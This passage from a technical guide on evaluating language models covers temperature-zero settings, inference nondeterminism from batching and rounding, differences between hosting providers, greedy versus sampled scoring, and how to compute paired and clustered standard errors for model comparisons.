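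Suppose the prompt asks for a name for a character in a sea story. In 20 answers at temperature 1, the model gives five names, which appear 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 times, so 90 of the 380 ordered pairs of answers match, or 24%. If the setting works, almost all the answers at temperature 0 should be the same. For example, if one name appears 19 times and another once, 90% of pairs match. If the server ignores the setting, the share of matching pairs at temperature 0 should also be near 24%.

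The prompt must have more than one likely answer. If one answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, there is about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that all 20 runs will produce it, making the two settings look alike even if both work. Arithmetic questions are unsuitable for the same reason. Long answers, such as stories, can diverge even at temperature zero, so all 20 may differ at both settings. The evaluator should therefore compare only their opening words.

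Comparing the spread of answers can't distinguish temperature 0 from a very low temperature such as 0.01, but that difference rarely matters. The comparison can also fail if a service stores answers and returns the same one to repeated requests, because answers would then appear not to vary at any temperature.

Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so a tester can check more directly whether every chosen token was the most probable one, as it should be under greedy decoding. If the top token had a probability of 0.9 at each step, sampling would pick it 50 times in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Under OpenAI's rule, users can't request these probabilities or set the temperature when reasoning is on.

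Finally, the evaluator should log each request as it leaves the computer, because the client library may have dropped a temperature setting that appears in the script. This log would reveal the problem that TanStack describes, but not OpenRouter's treatment of Opus 4.7, since in that case the request still includes the temperature when it leaves the evaluator's computer. Logging can also fail silently. Crosley warns that Anthropic's Python library has changed the component that sends its requests, and that monitoring tools built for the old component no longer detect those requests.

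Checking the documentation and the log takes almost no effort, and the spread test needs only 40 short answers per model. An evaluator should run the spread test on every model, with the same endpoint and reasoning effort as the main test, and repeat it if the model, endpoint or reasoning effort changes. If the log records a temperature of zero but the answers vary as much at 0 as at 1, the paper should not claim that the model ran at temperature zero.

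### When one model cannot be set

If even one model in the comparison can't run at temperature zero, the best fallback is to run all of them at their providers' defaults, ask each question several times and report the average. Running the adjustable models at zero and the rest at their defaults would bring back the temperature difference the evaluator wanted to remove.

The defaults may be more alike than an evaluator expects. Kimi K3 accepts only a temperature of 1.0, Gemini 3.6 Flash defaults to it, and it is the recommended value for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Top-p still differs, at 0.95 for the Kimi and Gemini models and 1.0 for DeepSeek outside agentic work. A comparison at temperature 1 can therefore include several current models that a comparison at zero would exclude.

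If a request omits the temperature, a router may set its own value instead of leaving the provider's default in place. According to OpenRouter's *Parameters*, the router fills in some missing values, including a temperature of 1.0. The evaluator should therefore send requests directly to the provider where possible, or confirm what the router adds.

The report should state whether the request for temperature zero took effect for each model. It could say, "We used each provider's default sampling settings and asked every question five times. Kimi K3 does not accept a temperature of zero, and the setting has no effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash." To compare with older results at temperature zero, an evaluator can run the models that support it at both zero and the default, and publish the two sets of scores separately.

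## Testing whether repeated runs at temperature zero agree

Most commercial servers can return different texts for the same prompt even when a model really runs at temperature zero, so evaluators who ask each question only once can't count on a repeatable result. Atil and colleagues documented the problem in 2024, and later work has largely explained it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic", as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval*, a test of models' cultural values.

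### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order of an addition can then change its result. Take a computer that keeps three digits. If it adds 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238 and rounds that to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with the lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example in ordinary computer arithmetic:

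(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

To compute its token scores, a model calculates many sums, some with thousands of terms. The order in which it adds the terms depends on how busy the server is. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, have many cores that work in parallel, so servers process several users' requests together as a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up its own sums from start to finish. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds up their results. This saves time but changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.

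A change in rounding slightly alters the token scores. This doesn't affect the output as long as the top token has a clear lead. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and greedy decoding will pick a different token. Every later token is then generated from a different context, which can even turn a refusal into an answer.

When a model generates text, the software almost always fixes the order in which the GPU adds its cores' results, according to Thinking Machines Lab. Outputs are therefore unlikely to differ because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, which is another common explanation. In the lab's test, a GPU repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and returned exactly the same result each time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also reports bit-identical results when the GPU model,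 software, number format and division of the model among GPUs stay constant, although changing the batch size can still alter them. Someone who knew every request in the batch could therefore predict a server's output, but users know only their own requests.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero and with reasoning off. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

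The 992 answers that agreed at token 103 still diverged into at least 72 different texts, so most of the variation arose later. Both birthplaces are correct, so all the answers would have scored the same on an exam question about where Feynman was born.

The lab then replaced the server's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones. These add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, at least for this model and prompt.

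Repeatable output took longer to produce. With its standard settings, vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with a smaller Qwen model. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. An improved version took 42 seconds, handling 38% fewer requests per second than the standard version. Didenko and colleagues give a similar slowdown of about 33% for deterministic serving.

Newer software may have removed most of this slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on its model, claims batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead". *Detent* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, another program for running models, both have batch-invariant modes, and in its title claims "Near-Stock Speed" for a newer method. Both speed claims come from the software's own developers. Evaluators who run a model on their own server can turn such a mode on, but customers of a hosted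 service depend on the provider to do it. Didenko and colleagues found no provider that guarantees deterministic output.

### Numerical precision and reasoning models

The fewer digits a computer keeps, the larger its rounding differences. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compared three number formats under greedy decoding. BF16, a common choice for running models, stores 7 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same prompts, using 12 combinations of hardware and batch size: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 combinations, which measures how far a typical score lies from the average.

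| Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME'24, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is nearly three problems. MATH500 has 500 problems, which alone would reduce 9.15 points to about 2.2 if each answer switched between right and wrong independently of the others. The measured 1.04 is smaller still, perhaps because the model can solve most MATH500 problems however it words its reasoning.

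The reasoning models varied more than the others, probably because their outputs are so long. A single near-tie between the two most likely tokens is enough to send a run in a new direction. If one token in a thousand were a near-tie, a 20-token answer would contain one about 2% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer more than 99% of the time. Yuan and colleagues also found that reasoning models often give the top two tokens almost the same probability.

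In one of their examples, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. One rounding step in one token's score could explain why the top token changed, because BF16 can store only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If two scores in that range differ by 0.125, one token is 1.13 times as likely as the other, which is the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91.

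FP32 removes nearly all the variation but takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32, which is about as repeatable as full FP32 and uses 34% less memory.

The importance of the variation that remains at temperature zero depends on the length of the task. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, accepts this variation because only the few items on which a model's top choices are nearly tied can change. This is reasonable for short answers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found much more variation on long tasks. Three models tried to fix 500 software problems with tools, ten times under each set of conditions. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems in one harness. The total score varied at least as much at temperature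 zero as with sampling in all six pairings of model and harness. The tools may have added some variation of their own, but one run at temperature zero was clearly not enough for this kind of work.

### Background temperature

In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) express a service's hidden variation as a background temperature. This is the temperature at which a perfectly repeatable system would vary as much as the service does at temperature zero.

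Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano 200 questions 100 times each at temperature zero, cutting off every answer after 32 tokens. For each question, they recorded the share of the 100 answers that matched the most common one. They then put the same questions to a small open model on their own machine, at many temperatures between 0 and 1, and looked for the temperature that produced the most similar set of shares. The best match was 0.05 with this model and 0.10 with a different open model, so they reported the average, 0.075.

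At that temperature, the model would pick a token scoring 0.1 below the top one about a fifth of the time, but would almost never pick one scoring a full point below. Like rounding differences, this affects only near-ties.

On 30 of the questions, the same method gave 0.065 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for xAI's Grok 3 mini and 0 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which gave the same answer to a question all 100 times. These figures are rough, since the estimate for GPT-4.1 nano doubled when the reference model changed. The 32-token cutoff also makes the test easy to pass. It would have ended every answer about Feynman before token 103, and Qwen3-235B would have appeared perfectly repeatable. Claude's result is therefore little evidence about long answers.

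To find out whether one model's lead over another is noise, an evaluator has to repeat the test and compare the scores. Messina and Scotta suggest that a lead may be noise if it is smaller than the background temperature, but a temperature and a difference in scores have no common unit, so their sizes can't be compared.

### One model name, several systems

Two services that offer the same open model can differ by far more than rounding. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b through eleven providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with reasoning effort set to high and 32 runs per provider. Six providers had a median score of 93.3%. Amazon's was 83.3%, Microsoft Azure's 80.0% and CompactifAI's 36.7%.

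CompactifAI sells highly compressed versions of open models, which probably explains its score. Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, as a Microsoft employee confirmed, so every request ran at medium effort. Microsoft updated its servers, and by 20 August Azure scored 93.3%. An evaluator who tested Azure before and after the update would have recorded a 13-point gain for an unchanged model. Amazon's score had meanwhile fallen to 80.0%, and Willison gives no reason for either of its low scores.

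Providers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited 104 endpoints that served 14 open models through OpenRouter. The providers declared formats from 16 bits down to 4, or declared none, and prices for the same model differed by up to a factor of thirty.

The number of bits used to store a model's weights doesn't reliably predict how a test result will change. *HindsightBench* (2026), a test of whether models use their knowledge of later events in decisions set in the past, ran the same Qwen weights in three formats. Compared with the 8-bit reference, all three of its measures held steady at 4 bits, but one shifted too much to count as steady at 16 bits.

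*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists other changes a provider can make without changing the model's name. The provider may fine-tune the model, add a safety layer, rewrite prompts, change the default decoding settings or send requests to a related model.

Endpoints still differed a year after the gpt-oss comparison, though not for every model. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosted endpoints with its own copy of each model, run from the official weights. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the copy within the margin of error. But some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of tool calls, while the copy scored 37%, and some produced far fewer thinking tokens at the same effort level.

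A single endpoint can also change without notice. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by which facts they get right and wrong, and rechecks endpoints against their own earlier answers. By the ninth week, the error rate for one of eleven reference endpoints, a large Qwen model, had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would have had a 2.3% chance of appearing at any one endpoint, and about a 23% chance of appearing at one or more of the eleven. But the same shift appeared on the model's official API, which makes a real change more likely.

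### A test with ten runs

An evaluator can measure most of this variation with a small pilot, sending a random subset of the exam, say 50 questions, to each model 10 times with the same settings as the main test. The ten runs should be spread over several days and different hours. Runs sent within a few minutes of one another may encounter similar server load and the same software version, so they could agree better than runs a week apart. If the requests go through a router, the evaluator should name one provider and turn off fallbacks to others, as *Forty Questions* did. Otherwise the runs may reach several different systems.

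The evaluator then reports how often the texts match, how often the final answers match and how much the total score varies. For model A from the invented comparison, the results might look like this:

| Invented results for model A, 50 questions, 10 runs | |
|---|---|
| Questions with the same text in all 10 runs | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Questions with the same final answer in all 10 runs | 44 of 50 (88%) |
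| Lowest and highest total score | 34 and 37 of 50 (68% and 74%) |

The texts match least often because a model can word the same solution in many ways. On 38 questions, model A changed its wording but not its answer. Its answer changed on six others. Suppose one of those six answers moved only between two wrong options, which can't affect the score, and the other five moved between right and wrong. The total could then have varied by up to five questions, but it varied by three because some gains and losses cancelled out. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On MATH500 in BF16, the Qwen-based reasoning model's texts diverged on over 90% of problems, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points.

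The spread of the total score matters most for a ranking. For someone using a model to decide individual cases, such as insurance claims, agreement between the final answers matters more, because the total can stay stable while the decision on a particular claim changes from one run to the next. Checking whether the full texts match is useful for diagnosis. If every text matches across days, a single run is enough to represent that endpoint for now. If the first five runs agree with one another and so do the last five, but the two groups differ, the provider probably changed something in between.

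Scores vary more between runs on 50 questions than on the whole exam. If answers to different questions change independently, model A's 6-point spread would shrink to about 2 points on all 500 questions. A, which leads B by 5 points, would then probably still outscore it in a repeat run, as long as B's score varies no more than A's. But a server update can shift many answers in the same direction, and a longer exam does not average out that shift. The standard error of A's score must also account for the choice of exam questions, so it is not the same as the 2-point spread.

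The evaluator should give the number of runs next to each figure, since ten runs have more chances to disagree than three. If a reasoning model hides its thinking, the evaluator can compare only the visible text, so the runs may look more alike than they were.

An evaluator with a server can also look for the cause of differences between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which the same prompt runs 50 times in batches of the same size, with different random questions filling the rest of each batch. If the results vary, the other requests in the batch are the likely cause. The evaluator can then repeat the test with a batch-invariant mode turned on.

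### Repeatable and valid results

A measurement can be repeatable, giving the same result each time, without being valid, which means measuring what the evaluator claims it measures. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) provides an example. TinyLlama, a small model, repeated its own output perfectly within both BF16 and FP16, but the outputs in the two formats were identical in only 41% of cases. Two evaluators who each tested a different format could both report perfect repeatability and still publish different results for "TinyLlama at temperature zero".

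Repeating a test can't reveal an error that every run shares. Artificial Analysis ran its mathematics test on Azure 32 times, and the median score was still 13 points too low for a model at high effort, because the server did not apply that setting to any request. Batch-invariant kernels and greedy decoding could have made all 32 runs bit-for-bit identical without correcting the error. The other providers' higher scores revealed the problem.

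## What a temperature-zero score measures, and how large its error is

Suppose the server repeats every answer exactly, so that model A gets 355 exam questions right in every run at temperature zero. The evaluator still needs to know what that number measures and how far it might be from A's score on other questions of the same kind.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete answer, as the example with "Yes" and "No" showed. It can also miss the answer that the model usually gives. Imagine a model that answers an arithmetic problem with an opening word followed by a number. At temperature 1 it opens with "Let" 60% of the time and with "First" 40% of the time, and the chance of each number depends on the opening:

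| | Answers 12 | Answers 15 | Answers 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "Let" (0.6) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After "First" (0.4) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Overall | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

Greedy decoding starts with "Let" and answers 12 every time. The sequence "Let" followed by 12 has a probability of 0.24, which is lower than the 0.36 for "First" followed by 15. With sampling at temperature 1, the model answers 15 in 57% of runs and 12 in 28%. If 15 is correct, the model scores 0 on this question with greedy decoding and 0.57 on average with sampling. If 12 is correct, it scores 1 with greedy decoding and 0.28 on average with sampling.

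A model's greedy score is the share of questions it gets right with greedy decoding. Its sampled score is the average share it gets right over repeated answers drawn at a temperature above zero. This estimates how often someone using the model at that temperature would get a correct answer. Both are reasonable measures of capability, but they can differ for the same model on the same test.

### Miller's argument against lowering the temperature

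Many evaluators choose temperature zero to reduce noise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. His argument uses variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that could have been in it. For each question, the model has some chance p of answering correctly. Scores then vary for two reasons: p differs between questions, and an answer to any one question can turn out right or wrong. The two variances add up:

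variance of a score = variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p) within questions

Dividing this variance by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error, which measures how far the test score typically is from the score the model would get on the larger set.

Suppose a model answers each question on a true/false test with a single token, and that at temperature 1 its probability p of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if p is above one half and always gets it wrong if p is below. The variance within questions disappears, but half the questions now score 1 and the other half 0, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged,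 but all of it now comes from the choice of questions.

Repeating the test can average out only the variance within questions. On 500 questions of this kind, the standard errors are as follows:

| Runs per question | Standard error at temperature 1 | Standard error at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 4 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
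| No limit | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |

With one run, the two temperatures give equally precise scores, because scores of 0 and 1 with a mean of m always have a variance of m(1 − m), however that variance divides between and within questions. Greedy decoding therefore makes a single run more precise only if it changes the mean, and repeating the run doesn't improve precision as it would with sampling.

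Repeating questions improves precision less per answer than adding new ones, though. Ten runs on 500 questions take 5,000 answers and reduce the standard error to 1.4 points. One run on 1,250 different questions gives the same standard error with a quarter of the answers. An evaluator who has more good questions should usually use them before repeating the old ones.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In Miller's example, each question's chance p of a correct sampled answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the sampled score is 2/3. Three quarters of that range lies above one half, so the greedy score is 3/4. The variance between questions also rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. If p instead runs from 0 to 1 with density 2p, the two scores are again 2/3 and 3/4.

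A shift of eight points would do little harm to a ranking if every model gained equally, but the gain depends on how a model's chances of answering correctly vary across questions. Suppose model C has a 0.6 chance of being right on every true/false question, while model D is certain to be right on 70% of them and wrong on the rest. With sampling, C scores 60% and D scores 70%, but with greedy decoding C scores 100% and D still scores 70%. Real models are less tidy, but the example shows that a ranking can depend on the temperature even when all the models share it.

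For tests with one-token answers, Miller recommends averaging the probability the model assigns to the correct token over all the questions. This estimates the same score as sampling answers but removes the variance within questions, so one run is as precise as unlimited repeats. The method needs a service that returns token probabilities. It doesn't work when a model reasons first, because the probability of the final answer then depends on which reasoning the model happened to write. In that case, he recommends sampling repeated answers at the normal temperature.

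### When greedy decoding is a good choice

Miller's exception for studying a model at a particular temperature covers many practical cases. A company that will run a model at temperature zero needs the greedy score, because the sampled score measures the model at a setting the company won't use. A single greedy run also takes less compute than repeated sampling and is no less precise than a single sampled run.

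When two similar models are compared, one greedy run can be less noisy than one sampled run. Suppose both models have the same chance of success on every question, with the chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding gives them identical scores. With one sampled answer per question, the gap between their scores on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.6 points, entirely from random variation in the sampled answers.

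The same rounding of chances to 0 or 1 can make a small difference look large. If one model had a 0.51 chance of answering each true/false question correctly and the other had a 0.49 chance, their greedy scores would be 100% and 0%. An evaluator can't tell from greedy scores alone which of these situations is closer to the truth, but a few sampled runs would show how many questions have chances near one half.

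A single greedy run also misses behaviour that a model shows only occasionally. Didenko and colleagues cite a framework called Stochastic CHAOS, whose developers argue for repeated sampling partly for this reason. Missing such behaviour matters most for harmful requests, because an attacker can ask again.

### How much the two scores differ in practice

When a model's chance of answering correctly is close to 0 or 1 on most questions, greedy decoding and sampling give similar scores. For example, a model with a 0.95 chance on 70% of true/false questions and a 0.05 chance on the rest scores 70% with greedy decoding and an average of 68% with sampling. Large differences require many questions that the model could easily get right or wrong, or long answers where greedy decoding produces an atypical response.

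Fang and colleagues' programming test gave almost the same average with greedy decoding as with sampling. They also report results for each of the 13 models at several temperatures. The score runs from 0 to 10 and rises with the number of rounds a program survives, with extra weight for long runs.

| Model | Score at temperature 0 | Score at temperature 0.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 7.69 | 7.69 | 0.00 |
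| GPT-4.1 | 7.36 | 7.21 | −0.14 |
| o4-mini | 7.32 | 7.43 | +0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 7.04 | 6.61 | −0.43 |
| OpenCoder-8B-Instruct | 6.49 | 5.63 | −0.87 |
| Codestral-22B | 5.44 | 4.73 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.64 | 1.25 | −1.39 |

Raising the temperature from zero to 0.8 lowered the average score across all 13 models from 6.45 to 5.99, and about nine tenths of the fall came from the six models that had scored lowest at zero. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than half its score, while the strongest model lost nothing. Small models would therefore trail large ones by more at 0.8 than at zero.

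The ranking changed much less than the scores. No model moved more than two places between temperatures 0 and 0.8. The largest change near the top was o4-mini's rise from fourth to second, but temperature may not have caused it. OpenAI doesn't support a temperature setting for some of its later reasoning models. If the setting also had no effect on o4-mini, its scores at the five temperatures are from five runs at the same temperature. They ranged from 7.32 to 7.62, so differences of 0.3 could then be ordinary variation between runs.

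Grover found a similar pattern on arithmetic. Between greedy decoding and temperature 1, Mixtral-8x7B's score went from 30.4% to 30.3% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 11.7% to 12.1%. OLMoE-7B, a base model without instruction training, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover concludes that instruction training makes a model less sensitive to temperature. That is plausible, because such training tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but the evidence is that one base model solved about five fewer problems out of 240.

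None of these scores shows that sampling harms a strong model's performance. Changing the temperature also doesn't seem to affect rankings on questions with no correct answer. Didenko and colleagues had models choose between two defensible courses of action. They ran 11 of their 20 models at a second temperature and found that the rank order held.

### Longer thinking and loops at low temperatures

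Setting the temperature to zero can change how much a reasoning model thinks even when it doesn't change the score. *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) had models write programs that build 3D objects in the modelling software Blender, from a description or pictures. It tested three Gemini 3 models (Flash, Flash Lite and Pro) on 212 objects at five temperatures from 0 to 2, with thinking set to high and three runs at each temperature.

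For Flash and Pro, no measure of quality differed clearly between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. When Pro worked from descriptions, for example, 69.2% of its programs ran successfully at temperature 0, 68.4% at 0.7 and 69.3% at 1.0. Flash Lite did best at 0.7. All three models did worst at 2.0, where Pro's success rate was about 10 points lower on descriptions and 18 points lower on pictures.

On descriptions, Flash Lite used about 4,000 thinking tokens per object at temperature 0.7 and about 63,000 at zero. One pass through the 212 objects cost $2.47 at 0.7 and $20.34 at zero, with no better result. Pro used fewer thinking tokens at zero than at 1.0. An evaluator who ran both models at zero would greatly overstate what Flash Lite costs in normal use, even though both models had the same setting.

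Gao and colleagues capped each response at 65,536 tokens. If thinking counted towards the cap, as it usually does, more than nine in ten responses must have used over half the cap for the average to reach 63,000. Thinking that is so consistently long looks more like looping than careful work on difficult objects.

Greedy decoding makes loops hard to escape. Once a model has written the same passage a few times, the repetition can make another copy the most probable continuation. If the chance of starting another copy is 0.9 each time, a sampling decoder escapes after ten copies on average, but a greedy decoder keeps repeating until a different continuation becomes the most probable or the response reaches the token limit. Loops were rare in ToolFailBench, however.

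In its prompting guide for Gemini 3, Google Cloud strongly recommends the default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The Blender test supports the warning for Flash Lite at zero, but not for every temperature below 1.0, since that model did best at 0.7. The test involved writing Blender programs, so Flash and Pro might still do worse at low temperatures on mathematical problems.

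Google's more recent Flash models ignore the temperature setting, so outside evaluators can't repeat this experiment on them. On models that still accept the setting, an evaluator should compare both scores and thinking-token counts at temperature zero and at the default. A large increase in thinking tokens at zero is a good reason to use the default, especially with a low token limit, which would cut off a looping response before it reaches an answer.

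### The error of A's lead over B

To find out how precise A's 5-point lead on the invented exam is, the evaluator needs to know which questions each model got right. Suppose the results overlap like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 285 | 70 | 355 |
| A wrong | 45 | 100 | 145 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

The models differ on only 115 questions. For each question, the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's, which gives 1 for the 70 questions only A got right, −1 for the 45 only B got right, and 0 for the other 385. The average difference is 0.05, and the standard error of that average follows from its variance:

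variance of the differences = (70 + 45)/500 − 0.05² = 0.2275

paired standard error = sqrt(0.2275/500) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured lead gives a 95% interval of 0.8 to 9.2 points. If the evaluator repeated the comparison many times with new questions from the same source, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true lead. The exam gives fairly good evidence that A is ahead under these settings, but the lead could be less than 1 point or as much as 9.

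An evaluator who knew only the two totals would have to calculate each model's standard error separately and combine them:

standard error of A's score = sqrt(0.71 × 0.29/500) = 2.0 points

standard error of B's score = sqrt(0.66 × 0.34/500) = 2.1 points

unpaired standard error of the lead = sqrt(2.03² + 2.12²) = 2.9 points

The interval is now about −0.8 to 10.8 points. It includes zero, so the same exam no longer shows clearly that A is ahead.

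Pairing helps because the two models tend to do well on the same questions. If the exam has many easy questions, both scores rise and the lead changes little. The unpaired calculation is done as if each model had taken a different exam. Miller calls the paired calculation a "free" reduction in variance because it needs no extra answers.

How much pairing reduces the standard error depends on how many questions both models got right, which readers can't work out from the totals. If A alone had got 30 questions right and B alone had got 5, the totals would still be 355 and 330, but the standard error would be 1.2 points. If those counts were 125 and 100, the totals would again be the same, but the standard error would be 3.0 points. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for every question, or at least the paired standard error.

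A ranking that ignores these errors can reflect noise. Miller compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks. Galleon leads on one, and Dreadnought leads on the other two by slightly wider margins, so a reader counting wins would choose Dreadnought. But when Miller calculates the paired errors, only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from zero. Dreadnought's 3.1-point lead on HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, has an interval that runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.0-point lead for Galleon.

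### Why a run with identical answers still has an error

The 2.1-point error on the difference comes from the choice of questions, so it would remain even on a fully repeatable server, where a greedy run would give 355 and 330 every time. Similarly, a poll of 500 voters has a margin of error even if every one of them would give the same answer tomorrow, because a different 500 voters might have answered differently.

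If the evaluator cares only about these 500 questions, the choice of questions adds no error, and A got 25 more of them right. This might be the case for a fixed professional exam, where the organisers want to know whether a model would have passed that year's paper. But "A is more capable than B" is a claim about questions that weren't on the exam, so that error applies. On an ordinary server, variation from batching adds a little more error.

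For short tests, the error from the choice of questions is large. If a model scores 50% on a 30-problem competition such as AIME'24, the standard error is 9 points, even if the model gives the same answers in every run.

The calculation assumes that the questions resemble a random sample of the ones the evaluator cares about. If they all come from one textbook, the interval applies only to questions from that textbook. The standard error also leaves out mistakes that affect every question, such as a temperature setting that never took effect.

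### Questions that come in groups

The standard errors above treat the 500 questions as independent, but many tests contain related ones. A reading test may have several questions about each passage, and a multilingual test may include each problem in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five about different passages.

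Statisticians call each group a cluster. To calculate a clustered standard error for a comparison, the evaluator adds up the differences between A and B within each cluster and measures how much the totals vary. The standard error is about the same as without clustering if results within a cluster are unrelated, but each cluster counts as a single question if they always move together.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests:

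| Test | Structure | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 questions on 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 questions from 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The correction triples the standard error on DROP, so its 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. It makes little difference on RACE-H. Both are reading tests, so an evaluator has to calculate the size of the correction and can't guess it from the type of test.

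Suppose the invented exam has 100 passages with five questions each. An approximate correction uses the design effect, a formula by the statistician Kish that Didenko and colleagues cite:

design effect = 1 + (questions per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

If the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.3 within a passage, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 2.2, from 2.1 to 3.2 points, and the interval for A's lead becomes −1.2 to 11.2. The interval would include zero even with a correlation of just over 0.1. The evaluator should check where the exam's questions came from before claiming that A is ahead.

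### Using repeats correctly

Repeated answers to the same question form a cluster too. If the evaluator runs A's greedy test ten times on a repeatable server and treats the 5,000 answers as if they came from separate questions, the standard error of A's score appears to fall from 2.0 points to 0.6, but the score is no more precise, because the other nine runs are copies of the first. Sampled answers do differ, which makes the mistake less obvious, but the evaluator still has only 500 questions. The correct method is to average the runs for each question, then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages.

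At temperatures above zero, repeats reduce the error of a comparison by averaging out luck within questions. If each model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of the lead is

(variance between questions + variance within questions/K) / n

Here the variance between questions is the variance of the difference between the two models' chances of answering correctly, and the variance within questions is the sum of the two models' own variances. Suppose A's and B's exam answers had been single samples at temperature 1, and half of the variance of 0.2275 came from within questions. With five runs instead of one, the standard error would fall from 2.1 to 1.7 points. If the lead stayed at 5 points, the interval would be 1.8 to 8.2. With unlimited runs the standard error would still be 1.5 points, because repeats can't reduce the variance between questions.

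An evaluator can estimate the two parts from a pilot with several runs. If the model gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong, there is little variance within questions for repeats to remove. Didenko and colleagues describe an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of how dependable the scores were only from 0.347 to 0.365. In that case, varying something else, such as the questions, would have been a better use of the effort.

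The same variances show how many questions a comparison needs. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a true difference of δ, Miller's formula comes to

number of questions = 7.85 × variance of the differences / δ²

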